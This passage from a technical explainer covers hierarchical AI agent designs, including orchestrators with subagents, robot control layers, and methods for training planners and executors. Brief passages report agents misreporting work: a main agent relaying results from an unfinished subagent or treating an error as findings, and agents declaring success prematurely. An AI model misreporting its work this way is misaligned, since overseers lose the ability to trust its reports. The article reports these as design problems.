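Anthropic reports that this design, with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. The post does not give the two scores, so the gain could be a rise from 20 to 38 per cent, or from 50 to 95. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the structure, a common weakness when developers compare their own systems. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system in this test probably used nearly four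 times as many tokens as the single agent.

Those extra tokens may explain much of the gain. Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, the web search test, and found that the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. It concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. Without a controlled comparison, we can't know whether a flat agent allowed the same number of tokens would have done nearly as well or would have filled its context and stopped.

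In 2025, Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit for this design because they have fewer parts that can run in parallel. Coding tools have adopted subagents anyway, partly to keep test logs and search results out of the main context.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, lists what a new subagent receives. The main agent writes it a message describing the task. The software usually adds the subagent's standing instructions, the project's written rules and a snapshot of the code repository's state. The subagent doesn't see the main conversation or the files the main agent has already read. (A variant called a fork inherits the whole conversation.) When the subagent finishes, a summary of its work returns to the main agent, which can later reopen the subagent with its full history.

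By July 2026, Claude Code ran subagents in the background by default so that the main agent could keep working. This makes it harder to know whether a subgoal is finished. In earlier versions, the main agent sometimes reported results from a subagent that was still running. If a server error ended a subagent's run, the main agent could receive the error message as if it were the subagent's findings. The software now sends a notification when a subagent finishes and reports such errors as failures.

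The coding tool Codex offers a stricter way of reporting. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental mode in which Codex reads a table and starts one worker for each row. Each worker must call a reporting function exactly once, and the user can require the report to contain particular fields. If a worker stops without reporting, the software marks its row with an error. Required fields only help with problems that somebody thought to ask about. In the migration, a required field for changes in behaviour might have prompted the billing subagent to mention that times now arrive in UTC.

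Developers also differ on who should decide to delegate. In Claude Code, the main agent can start a subagent whenever a task matches the subagent's description. In documentation from September 2026, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's tool for longer work delegates only when users ask, except at the highest setting, Ultra, where it can also delegate on its own. OpenAI recommends parallel subagents mainly for tasks that involve reading, because several agents editing the same code can interfere with each other.

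### Planners in between

A large task may need more than one level of planning. In the variant that Weber calls the hierarchical planner-executor, a top planner makes a rough plan, planners below it refine the parts, and workers at the bottom carry them out. In the migration, the billing subagent could become a mid-level planner and divide its 50 files among five subagents of its own. If one batch failed its tests, the billing planner could reassign the work without involving the orchestrator, which would still receive only one 500-token report.

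The extra level also makes information more likely to be lost. Suppose whoever writes a report includes the change to UTC 80 per cent of the time. The change then has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the orchestrator through one level of reporting, and a 64 per cent chance through two.

Costs can also grow quickly. If every agent starts five others for five levels, the total is 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents. Claude Code doesn't allow subagents more than five levels below the main conversation. As of May 2026, Codex allowed only one level by default, and OpenAI warned that deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation.

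### Why the levels of a robot run at different speeds

In software, the lower level can usually wait for instructions because the files don't change while the orchestrator produces its next output. A moving robot has less time. Suppose it walks at one metre per second and should step back from anything closer than 20 centimetres. If a planner looks at the scene every two seconds, the robot walks two metres between looks and may hit an obstacle before the planner sees it. With a simple program checking the distance 100 times a second, the robot moves only one centimetre between checks. Chen and colleagues doubt that faster models will solve the delay problem, since small models respond quickly but plan poorly, while the most capable ones add seconds of delay.

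*Helix*, a 2025 announcement by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a model that controls a robot's whole upper body with two networks, named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast and slow thinking. System 2, the slow network, has 7 billion parameters and interprets images and instructions 7 to 9 times a second. System 1, the fast network, has 80 million parameters and issues movement commands 200 times a second, or between 22 and 29 for each update from System 2. These figures are from the company's write-up, as reported by Alex Knowledge Base, a third-party wiki.

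System 2 sends System 1 a vector of numbers instead of a sentence. A vector can carry details that would be hard to put into words, although a person can't read it to find out what the robot is about to do. System 1 also receives the camera images directly, so it can respond if an object moves between updates from System 2. It also estimates how much of the task is complete, which helps the robot move on from one behaviour to the next.

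In 2026 Figure added a level below these two. Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0 as a network of 10 million parameters that sends commands to the robot's joints 1,000 times a second. System 1 now sets the target joint positions, and System 0 handles balance and contact with objects. According to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, System 0 replaced more than 109,000 lines of code. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run without human help. This is the company's own account, and the demonstration doesn't show how a single network would have performed.

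### Four loops at once

TypeGo, the system that Chen and colleagues built for their four-legged robot, keeps several planners running while the robot moves. It has four levels, each with its own loop:

- S3, the scheduler, runs every two seconds and decides which tasks are active.
- S2, the task decomposer, divides a task into subtasks in plain text, each with a criterion for success. It also lists events to watch for, and reviews its work every two seconds.
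- S1, the action planner, turns the current subtask into calls to the robot's skills, such as searching or approaching, and keeps up to three of them ready in a queue.
- S0, the reflex level, checks simple conditions 100 times a second and responds without consulting a language model.

Suppose a user asks the robot to find an apple, report back, and take a picture whenever it sees a ball. S2 writes two subtasks, the first of which is complete when the robot has found an apple or has nowhere left to search. The ball goes on the list of events. While the robot is still standing up, S1 prepares the next two steps, which are to search and then to approach the apple if it is visible or move on if it isn't. If a ball appears, S1 interrupts the current skill and plans a response. Meanwhile, S2 rereads the record of actions and the latest observations, then keeps or changes the remaining subtasks.

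Users also write reflexes in plain language, such as "step back half a metre if anything comes within 20 centimetres." A language model translates the rule into a short program in advance, and S0 runs it. S0 has the highest priority of the four, so it can interrupt whatever the planners have started.

A robot with several tasks also needs a rule for what happens after an interruption. In TypeGo, the rule depends on where the interruption came from. If S3 pauses a search to greet a passer-by, the search resumes afterwards. If a user gives a new instruction, the robot abandons the old task unless the user asks for it to continue. Ranking the tasks would determine which one goes first, but not whether the robot should return to the other.

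In the tests, TypeGo took 0.87 seconds on average to begin its first action, compared with 1.46 for the ReAct agent and 3.27 for the planner that wrote a complete plan. It waited 0.62 seconds between skills, half as long as the ReAct agent. TypeGo started faster partly because a separate model on fast hardware proposed an immediate first action, while everything else in the comparison ran on GPT-5.4. That first action matched the eventual plan only about 60 per cent of the time. TypeGo also used about three times as many tokens as the ReAct agent and twenty times as many as the planner that wrote a complete plan.

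Its success rates were close to the ReAct agent's, with 8 successes against 7 on the blocked path and 6 each on the chair. The four loops made the robot more responsive, but there is little sign that they improved its choice of actions.

Planning ahead also causes delays when plans change. When a user interrupted a search and asked the robot to look left first, the interruption added 1.42 seconds to the two tasks, including 1.2 seconds to rebuild S1's queue. A single reflex took only 0.05 seconds because it didn't use a language model.

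### A language model above skills and controllers

The lower level does not have to use a language model. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four skills for a video game in which two teams of two compete to hold a zone. One skill moves a player to the zone, and the others are for fighting, defending the zone and retreating to find health. About twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B reads a description of the whole game, with health given as high, medium or low, and assigns one of the skills to each player on its team. Each skill receives only the information its own player can see and chooses movements 12.5 times a second.

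In this design, the model chooses a subgoal every half second, so each assignment lasts for about six of the lower level's decisions unless the model renews it. No component has to decide whether a subgoal is finished. In the terms of Sutton and colleagues, each skill is an option that ends after a fixed time.

Across 1,000 games, the team with the language model won 67.0 per cent and lost 19.2 per cent against a team trained by reinforcement learning without separate skills. The second team's players killed about two opponents for every death, but they rarely collected health and still lost most games. Against a team that followed hand-written rules, the language model's team won 46.4 per cent and lost 51.5 per cent. Hösch and colleagues call these two teams equivalent because the gap was not statistically significant, but that does not show that they are equally good. People found the language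 model's players harder to beat than those on either other team, and nine of fifteen participants thought the language model's players behaved most like humans.

Differences other than the levels may have helped the system beat the flat team. Its language model had information about the whole game, while each player on the flat team had information only about its own surroundings. Its skills were also trained for a combined 40 million steps, compared with 30 million for the flat team. Hösch and colleagues suggest several reasons why their system did not beat the hand-written rules: the model had no information about a skill's progress, it sometimes switched skills too early, and a new skill could start in a situation that its training had not covered.

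He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, put a language model above conventional controllers. One of their tasks is to manage traffic entering an expressway from eight ramps. The model reads traffic measurements, trends and forecasts and selects a mode for every ramp, and the software converts the modes into settings for the ramps' controllers. They write the lower level as

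a = π_low(s; Θ(z)),

where z is the model's decision for all the ramps, Θ turns it into settings such as thresholds, s is the state of the traffic, and a is the resulting set of actions. The language model never chooses a itself. It can pick a poor mode, but the controller still enforces whatever physical limits the engineers have built into it.

In a three-hour simulation, the language model makes a decision every three minutes (60 in total) and each controller makes one every minute (180 in total). In a second task, managing the batteries, solar panels and heating of a group of buildings, the model decides every 30 minutes and a conventional optimiser every 5. Conditions in both tasks change slowly enough for a language model to respond in time, so planning and control are separated more for reliable arithmetic and safe limits than for faster reactions. He et al. report that their system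 outperformed flat reinforcement learning, rule-based coordination and language models that were only prompted for the task, though all the tests took place in simulation.

### Common choices and disagreements

The table compares five of these systems.

| System | What passes down | What passes up | What ends a subgoal | What triggers a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Instructions in text | Findings in text | The subagent ends its search | The orchestrator finds the results insufficient |
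| Claude Code | A message in text | A summary | The subagent finishes, fails or reaches a limit | The main agent reads the summary |
| TypeGo | Subtasks in text, then skill calls | Observations and a record of actions | A criterion written by S2 | A two-second check, an event or a new task |
| Hösch and colleagues' game | The name of a skill | A description of the game | The next choice, half a second later | The clock |
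| He and colleagues' traffic control | A mode for each ramp | Measurements, trends and forecasts | The next choice, three minutes later | The clock |

In all of these architectures, the upper level omits details that the lower level fills in, and engineers decided in advance what kinds of levels to include and what could pass between them.

The designs differ most in how they end a subgoal. A timer is simple and always goes off, but it can cut a useful action short, as it sometimes did in the game. An agent that judges its own progress can take as long as the work requires, but it may stop too early or report success when something is still wrong. Tests are a more independent check, and they exist for much of the migration, but there is no comparable test for whether a research report has covered everything important.

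The designs also give the lower level different amounts of freedom. TypeGo's reflexes can interrupt the planners above them, which meets the need that Hartley and Pipitone identified in early robots. A subagent in Claude Code can report a problem, but the main agent may be busy with something else when the report arrives. In the game, a skill given an unsuitable assignment can only act on it until the model chooses again.

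Text is the most flexible interface because an orchestrator can use it to describe a subgoal that nobody anticipated, but the lower level may misinterpret that subgoal or be unable to carry it out. Restricting the choice to four skills or a few ramp modes prevents such mistakes but limits the agent to behaviours that engineers prepared. For instance, the game's players have no skill for luring opponents away from the zone, and the language model can't give them one however well it interprets the situation.

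## How can the levels be trained together?

In most of the systems described so far, engineers design the levels and use existing models without further training. Training can teach an upper level to choose better subgoals and a lower level to carry them out. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a reward when the whole task succeeds. The main difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions contributed to the result. When an agent with two levels fails, the subgoal may have been bad, or the lower level may have carried out a good subgoal badly.

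### One reward at the end of a long task

Suppose a task takes 40 steps with 4 possible actions at each, which gives 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, sequences of actions. If only one of them works, an agent choosing at random will need around that many attempts to earn its first reward. An upper level that chooses 4 subgoals in a row from a list of 5 has only 5⁴ = 625 plans to try.

The figure of 625 holds only if the list contains good subgoals and the lower level can already reach them. If the lower level still has to learn, and each subgoal takes 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences per subgoal. That is manageable if the agent finds out after each attempt whether it reached the subgoal. If it finds out only at the end of the task, it has to reach all four subgoals in the same attempt, and the number of sequences returns to 10²⁴.

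A language model can complete some tasks before it is trained on them. *HiPER* reports that the open model Qwen2.5-7B starts with a success rate of 14.1 per cent on the household tasks in ALFWorld. Rewards therefore arrive early in training, but each one carries little information. Simple methods give every action in a run the same credit, so if an agent takes 38 sensible steps and 2 bad ones and fails, training makes all 40 less likely. These errors average out slowly, over many runs.

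Suppose a task has four stages that each succeed 84 per cent of the time, so the whole task succeeds about half the time. Choosing a better action in one stage raises that stage's success rate to 87.4 per cent and the whole task's to about 52 per cent. An agent that learns only the final result needs about 5,000 runs with each choice to distinguish this improvement from chance (at two standard errors). If it also learns whether the stage succeeded, it needs about 850 runs with each.

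### Giving credit at two time scales

ArCHer, a 2024 method by Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, was an early attempt to divide credit in this way for language models. Its upper level learned to estimate the value of each complete message, and its lower level learned from those estimates which tokens to choose within a message. But neither level set a subgoal that lasted several turns.

*HiPER* adds such subgoals. At every turn a single model writes three things in order: the word KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal, and an action. If it chooses KEEP, it copies out the old subgoal, and if it chooses SWITCH, it writes a new one. Let s be the state, g the subgoal and a the action, and let q be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP. The probability of a run τ is then

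p(τ) = ∏ₜ π(qₜ | sₜ, gₜ₋₁) · π(gₜ | sₜ)^qₜ · π(aₜ | sₜ, gₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The second factor applies only when the model switches, and the last comes from the environment. The decision to switch works like the termination condition of an option, but the subgoals are written as free text instead of chosen from a fixed list.

Each of the three decisions gets its own advantage, or weight in training. A second network, the critic, estimates two values. V_high(s) is the expected reward when the model is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low(s, g) is the expected reward while it is pursuing g. Suppose a subgoal begins at turn b and the next one begins at turn b′. *HiPER* computes the advantages as follows:

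- action: δₜ = rₜ + γV_next − V_low(sₜ, g), where r is the reward and γ makes later rewards count for less. V_next is V_low(sₜ₊₁, g) while the subgoal continues and V_high at b′ when it ends. The advantage adds up δ from turn t to the end of the subgoal, with decreasing weights;
- subgoal: δ = R + γ^(b′−b) · V_high(s at b′) − V_high(s at b), where R is the discounted reward earned during the subgoal. This treats the whole stretch as one long step, and the advantage adds up δ over this subgoal and later ones, again with decreasing weights;
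- switch: (qₜ − βₜ) · (V_high(sₜ) − V_low(sₜ, gₜ₋₁)), where βₜ is the probability the model gave to switching.

Suppose an agent has to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, and success earns 10 points. Its first subgoal is to find a cup. The critic's estimate of the final score is 5 points at the start and 7 once the agent has found a cup and is about to choose its next subgoal. Without discounting, the first action gets an advantage of 7 − 5 = 2, even if the agent later fails to clean the cup. If credit depended only on the final result, that failure would give the same action 0 − 5 = −5. If continuing to look for a cup at this point is worth 4, and the model gave switching subgoals a probability of 0.2, then switching gets an advantage of 0.8 × (7 − 4) = 2.4 and keeping the subgoal gets −0.2 × (7 − 4) = −0.6.

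*HiPER* proves that if the critic is exact and the method uses no decreasing weights, these estimates are correct on average and the action advantages are no noisier than those of a flat method. However, the flat method in this proof uses the final result, while the hierarchical one replaces everything after the next switch with the critic's estimate. Flat methods often use a critic's estimates in the same way, so the proof doesn't show that hierarchical methods are always less noisy in practice.

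The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Agents could take up to 50 steps per task on ALFWorld and up to 15 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed, averaged over three training runs. PPO is a standard method that uses a critic. Instead of using a critic, GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

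| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

The advantage was larger on some tasks with several dependent stages. When the agent had to find two objects and put both in the same place, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time with HiPER and 79.2 per cent with GiGPO. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80 per cent success on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140. It used only 0.8 per cent more memory than PPO because its critic is a single network with two outputs.

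The flat agents in the table used the ReAct format, so the improvement might come from writing down subgoals. *HiPER* tested this by giving its own prompt to agents trained with the other methods. Before training, the new prompt reduced the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld from 8.3 to 2.9 per cent. After training, the success rate with the new prompt was higher than with ReAct for PPO (81.3 per cent, up from 68.2) and GiGPO (91.1, up from 86.7), but lower for GRPO (69.8, down from 71.1). Nearly half of HiPER's 27-point lead over ordinary PPO therefore came from the format, and its lead over GiGPO, the best of the other methods, shrank to 4.2 points.

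### Subgoals that never change, or change every turn

A model trained in this way can satisfy the format without planning. It can write a subgoal that covers the whole task and keep it to the end, or at every turn write a new subgoal that only describes the next action. Either way, it behaves like a flat agent that writes extra text. A reward for completing the task does not discourage this if the flat behaviour works well enough.

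*HiPER* discourages the model from keeping one subgoal for the whole task in two ways. Its prompt states that a subgoal should take only a few actions and must not be the whole task. Training also applies a small penalty each time the model chooses KEEP. With this penalty, the model switched subgoals more often early in training and later kept each one for several turns.

Without the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 76.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, below the 81.3 per cent that PPO achieved with the same prompt and no penalty. With penalties between 0.1 and 0.5, the model succeeded on 90.9 to 95.3 per cent. These results give little reason to think that the two-level credit system is enough by itself.

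The penalty may also help by encouraging the agent to finish sooner, regardless of how it uses subgoals. At the best setting, 0.3 per turn, an agent that keeps a subgoal for 40 turns loses 12 points, more than the 10 it gains for success. It can reduce this loss by switching subgoals or by finishing sooner. Testing PPO with a similar penalty would help separate the two effects.

### Supervised training for one level, trial and error for the other

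HiPER trains both levels at once, so each has to adapt while the other is changing. *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) trains them separately. Its planner and executor share one language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches on when that level is working. After each action, the executor reports whether it has reached the current subgoal. When it has, the planner writes the next one.

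The planner learns by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate the subgoals in a set of example runs. The executor learns by reinforcement learning, first from recorded runs and then by acting in the environment. In the second stage, training minimises

L = −E[exp(A/α) · log π(a | o, g)] + η · KL(π ‖ π_offline),

where o is the observation, g is the subgoal and A is the critic's estimate of how much better an action is than average. The first term makes good actions more likely. The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the executor close to what it learned from the recorded runs. The constants α and η set the strength of each effect.

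In two of the three environments, Park and Kwon also reward the executor each time it completes a subgoal, rather than only at the end of the task. This requires a program that detects when a subgoal is complete. The example runs for the planner must also contain good subgoals, so this method depends directly on the assumptions behind the count of 625.

Park and Kwon then tried every combination of the two kinds of training, using Llama-3.1 8B. Besides ALFWorld, they tested on ScienceWorld, where an agent does simple experiments such as building a circuit, and TextCraft, where it makes items from recipes. The table gives scores in per cent. "New" marks types of task that did not appear in training.

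| Planner | Executor | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | 60.5 | 28.2 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 22.5 |
| RL | Supervised | 48.8 | 22.0 | 53.6 | 50.7 | 12.5 |
| RL | RL | 57.6 | 30.5 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 18.0 |
| Supervised | RL | 67.6 | 30.7 | 57.9 | 56.4 | 35.6 |

A supervised planner with an executor trained by reinforcement learning (RL) scored highest on every test, though it barely led on the new ScienceWorld tasks. An RL planner with a supervised executor did worst on ScienceWorld and TextCraft, but on ALFWorld it beat the agent that had only supervised training, so RL does not always harm a planner.

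Park and Kwon blamed the planner's subgoals for only 2 of the agent's 54 failures on familiar ALFWorld tasks and 4 of 68 on new ones, and concluded that improving the executor mattered more. Letting the executor learn by acting raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, from 60.7 to 69.3 per cent on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, but only from 29.0 to 30.1 on new ones.

The two-level agent also needed separate weights for each level to beat a flat agent. With the same small model, the flat agent scored 56.0 per cent on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, while the two-level agent scored 60.7 per cent with separate weights and 45.6 per cent when its planner and executor shared one adapter. HiPER, however, uses the same weights for both levels and still beats its flat competitors, so separate weights are not always necessary.

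The two methods are hard to compare directly. On ALFWorld, Park and Kwon report a success rate of 7.5 per cent for a flat 3-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO, while *HiPER* reports 71.1 per cent for a flat GRPO agent half that size. HiPER's prompt lists the valid actions at each step, while the executor in Multi² gets only its subgoal and the current observation. The advantage of Multi² may also be overstated if the flat agents it was compared with had poor training settings.

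### Training only the orchestrator

Some developers take the opposite approach to Multi² and train only the upper level. The best-known example is Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator divides a task into subtasks that subagents run in parallel. According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, without roles or workflows written in advance. Training updates only the orchestrator's weights, while the subagents stay frozen.

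Freezing the subagents makes credit assignment easier. *Kimi K2.5*, Hugging Face's review of the model, explains that if both levels were learning, it would be hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from bad delegation or bad execution. The orchestrator also learns under steadier conditions, because the same instruction produces roughly the same behaviour throughout training. But the subagents don't improve. In the database migration, the billing subagent would never learn to mention that times now arrive in UTC, though the orchestrator might learn to ask about changes in behaviour.

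The orchestrator can also stop using its subagents. Kimi calls this serial collapse: the orchestrator does everything one step at a time even though it could run subtasks in parallel. A reward for starting subagents discourages this but creates the opposite problem, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents with nothing useful to do. According to the website Prompt Engineering Guide, Moonshot combines three rewards to avoid both, which can be written as

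R = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_performance.

The terms reward running subagents in parallel, having them complete their subtasks, and producing a good final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so eventually only the final result is rewarded. Training also counts the steps in the longest chain instead of the total. If three subagents take 10, 20 and 30 steps in parallel, they count as 30 steps, not 60. Adding a subagent lowers this count only if it shortens the longest chain.

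Moonshot reports that the swarm scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6 for a single agent, and finished suitable tasks 3 to 4.5 times faster. These figures don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from that of having many agents. An outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), found that Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other orchestrator it tested, but saved no more time by doing so than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* concludes that the time saved depends on avoiding repeated work and unnecessary waiting, not on the number of subagents.

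*E³-Orch* (2026) also freezes the lower level, but it assigns credit by branching a run at the orchestrator's decisions and trying several alternatives from the same point. Since the branches share everything up to that decision, comparing their results measures the decision's value more directly than comparing unrelated runs. The orchestrator gets credit for good results, low cost, and plans complete enough to carry out. The branches take extra computation, especially if each one starts several agents.

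An orchestrator can be trained with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *AOrchestra* (2026) does this with expert examples in which the orchestrator either delegates a subtask or finishes with an answer. This avoids the problem of delayed rewards, but an orchestrator trained only by imitation has no direct way to discover a better division of the work than those in its examples.

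Little public information exists about whether other companies train this kind of coordination. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works, found that public documents on Codex and Claude Code describe how their subagents work but not whether training covers delegation. Of the surveyed works, 23 assigned rewards or credit to whole agents, 8 to the orchestrator and only 2 to individual messages. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method designed specifically to train an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

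### When an agent learns to write its own context

Freezing one level is not possible when the same model writes the summaries and acts on them, as in context folding. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, studied what happens in this case. Let s₀ be the question. After the model writes a summary at turn t, its context becomes

sₜ = [s₀, summaryₜ].

A training step that changes how the model writes summaries also changes the contexts in which it acts. If a summary omits an important fact, the model acts badly and gets less reward. Training may then make both the summaries and the actions worse, until the model stops producing useful output.

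Shao and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that this breaks a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that observations don't depend on the policy. Even in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that learns to go to the kitchen will observe the kitchen more often. But summaries make the dependence much stronger, because a small change in writing style can alter every context that follows.

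There are two further problems. Summaries may make up only a tenth of the tokens in a run, so they get about a tenth of the training signal even when a later failure was due to a missing fact. Training is also slow because the context changes from turn to turn, which prevents the software from reusing its calculations. FoldAct makes three changes in response:

- It trains summary tokens and action tokens with separate losses. A summary gets an extra 0.2 if the agent used it and completed the task, and loses 0.2 if there was no information to summarise.
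- It adds a consistency loss, KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | hₜ)), where hₜ is the full history. This penalises the model when it acts differently with the summary than it would with the complete record.
- It computes the losses on a random half of the turns.

Like FoldGRPO, these rewards don't check what a summary contains. A summary that omits the change to UTC would still earn 0.2 if the agent happened to complete the task. The consistency loss comes closer because it penalises omissions that change what the model does next.

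Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching. Without the consistency loss, the model began to produce long, repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. Adding the loss kept training stable and responses short. Its effect on accuracy was less clear. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 26.7 to 29.5 per cent on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, but fell from 29.2 to 29.0 per cent on PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects. Skipping half the turns made little difference on five web search tests, with small gains on two and small losses on three.

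The consistency loss that stabilized FoldAct's training also made it nearly ten times slower, raising the time per step from 98 to 934 seconds, because the model has to process the full history again. That was still about a fifth of the time needed to train on the full history at every turn, which took about 4,850 seconds per step and ran out of memory. Processing the full history again may be impossible on the long tasks that most need folding. The loss also relies on the model acting well when it has the full history. Xia and colleagues found that some models give up early as failed searches fill their context, and a folding agent trained to match such a model could learn to give up early too.

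## Can the levels be discovered instead of designed?

Training can improve an agent's levels after engineers have laid them out. HiPER's designers decided that the model would write its subgoals as text, and Moonshot decided to put an orchestrator above a set of subagents. An agent could instead work out for itself which stretches of action belong together and when each one should end. Reinforcement learning researchers call this option discovery, and it has proved difficult. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, note that methods which learn options directly from rewards often end up with degenerate ones, such as an option that lasts for a single step or for the whole task.

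Some researchers therefore look for levels outside the model, in libraries of programs, the changes an agent causes in its environment, or the agent's own code. Kobayashi and colleagues looked inside a neural network and found that a model trained to predict the next action had already formed something like subgoals.

### Skills written as code

A programmer can turn a useful routine into an option by writing it as a function that the agent calls by name. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, used GPT-4 to write such functions. GPT-4 wrote a program for a task such as making a pickaxe, the software ran it in the game, and GPT-4 corrected it after errors. Another call to the model checked whether the task was complete, and if so, the software saved the program to a library with a description. Later programs could call the saved ones, so the library grew from simple routines to longer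 ones.

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, measured how much a library of this kind is worth. They used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 floors. A successful game takes tens of thousands of turns, and a single mistake can end it. Their library, CodeHack, contains 78 skills for the game, including explore, fight_melee and emergency_escape. Each skill fits the definition of an option by Sutton and colleagues, with the history h in place of the state because the player never has full information about the dungeon:

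- the initiation set contains all histories, so a skill can start at any time;
- the policy π(a | h) is a Python program that makes a move, reads the result and makes the next one;
- the termination condition β(h) is 1 when the skill has finished or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health.

The upper level is a language model that reads a text description of the situation and names a skill. If it names "explore", that program may make many moves, and the model chooses again only when the program finishes or a monster attacks.

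Cupiał and colleagues compared agents that could choose only single moves, only skills, or both. The table gives averages over 14 language models that had no training on the task.

| Measure | Single moves | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game, per cent | 0.69 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Deepest floor reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Tokens per game, millions | 6.72 | 3.54 | 1.74 |
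| Cost per game, dollars | 4.35 | 1.36 | 0.59 |

The skills nearly tripled progress, but the average agent still got only 2 per cent of the way through the game. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, reached the fourth floor in 84 per cent of games with skills and 3 per cent with single moves. The larger Llama models gained more from the lower level. Its skills multiplied the depth reached by 1.7 for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 3.0 for one with 70 billion.

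Offering single moves alongside the skills more than doubled the cost without improving average performance, but it helped when the skill library had gaps. When Cupiał and colleagues removed one family of skills at a time, performance generally dropped less for agents that could also use single moves. These agents could handle an awkward situation one move at a time and then return to the skills.

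Skills also sped up learning. After the same number of reinforcement learning updates, two models had gained on average 7.2 times as much depth when using skills as when using single moves. However, each training rollout contained 16 decisions, and one skill can cover many moves, so the agents with skills also experienced more of the game.

Cupiał and colleagues supplied the skills, so their results show how much good skills help but not whether an agent can find them. Voyager's approach needs a model that can recognise which routines will be useful again, and a reliable check that each program works. An undetected fault in a saved skill can affect every program that calls it.

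### Subgoals from changes in the environment

An agent can also act first and treat each important change it causes as a possible subgoal. Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that does this, called LLM-SOARL. In a simulated office, four yes-or-no facts describe the situation: whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail. The system works as follows:

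1. At first the agent has only one option, which takes random actions until one of the facts changes.
2. The system records the facts before and after. If the change is new, it becomes a possible step in a plan, and the system creates an option for bringing it about.
3. A conventional planner looks for a sequence of known steps that earns more reward than the previous plan.
4. The agent runs the options in that order. Each option learns by reinforcement learning and gets a bonus when it brings about its change.
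5. If the plan ends before the episode does, the agent goes back to random actions and looks for new changes.

The system also adds an exploration reward of c(1 − success rate) to steps it is still learning, where c is a constant. This makes the planner more likely to include steps that often fail, so the agent can practise them.

After the system finds an option, the language model names it. For example, if the facts change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0), the agent had coffee and has now delivered it, so the model labels the option act(coffee, office). If the option succeeds often enough, the system saves it under that label. When the agent later discovers an option with the same label, the system compares the two policies and uses the more accurate one. An agent that has learned to carry coffee to the office may then not have to relearn the route when the office changes slightly. Yao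 and colleagues report that their system learned from less data and transferred better to related tasks, both in the office and in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

The system discovers which changes to the four facts are possible and how to produce them, but people chose those facts. It could not discover that clearing a blocked corridor is a useful subgoal, because clearing it would change none of the four facts. Some earlier systems used a language model to propose subgoals, which avoids a fixed list but depends on the model correctly predicting what the environment allows.

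### Searching over whole agents

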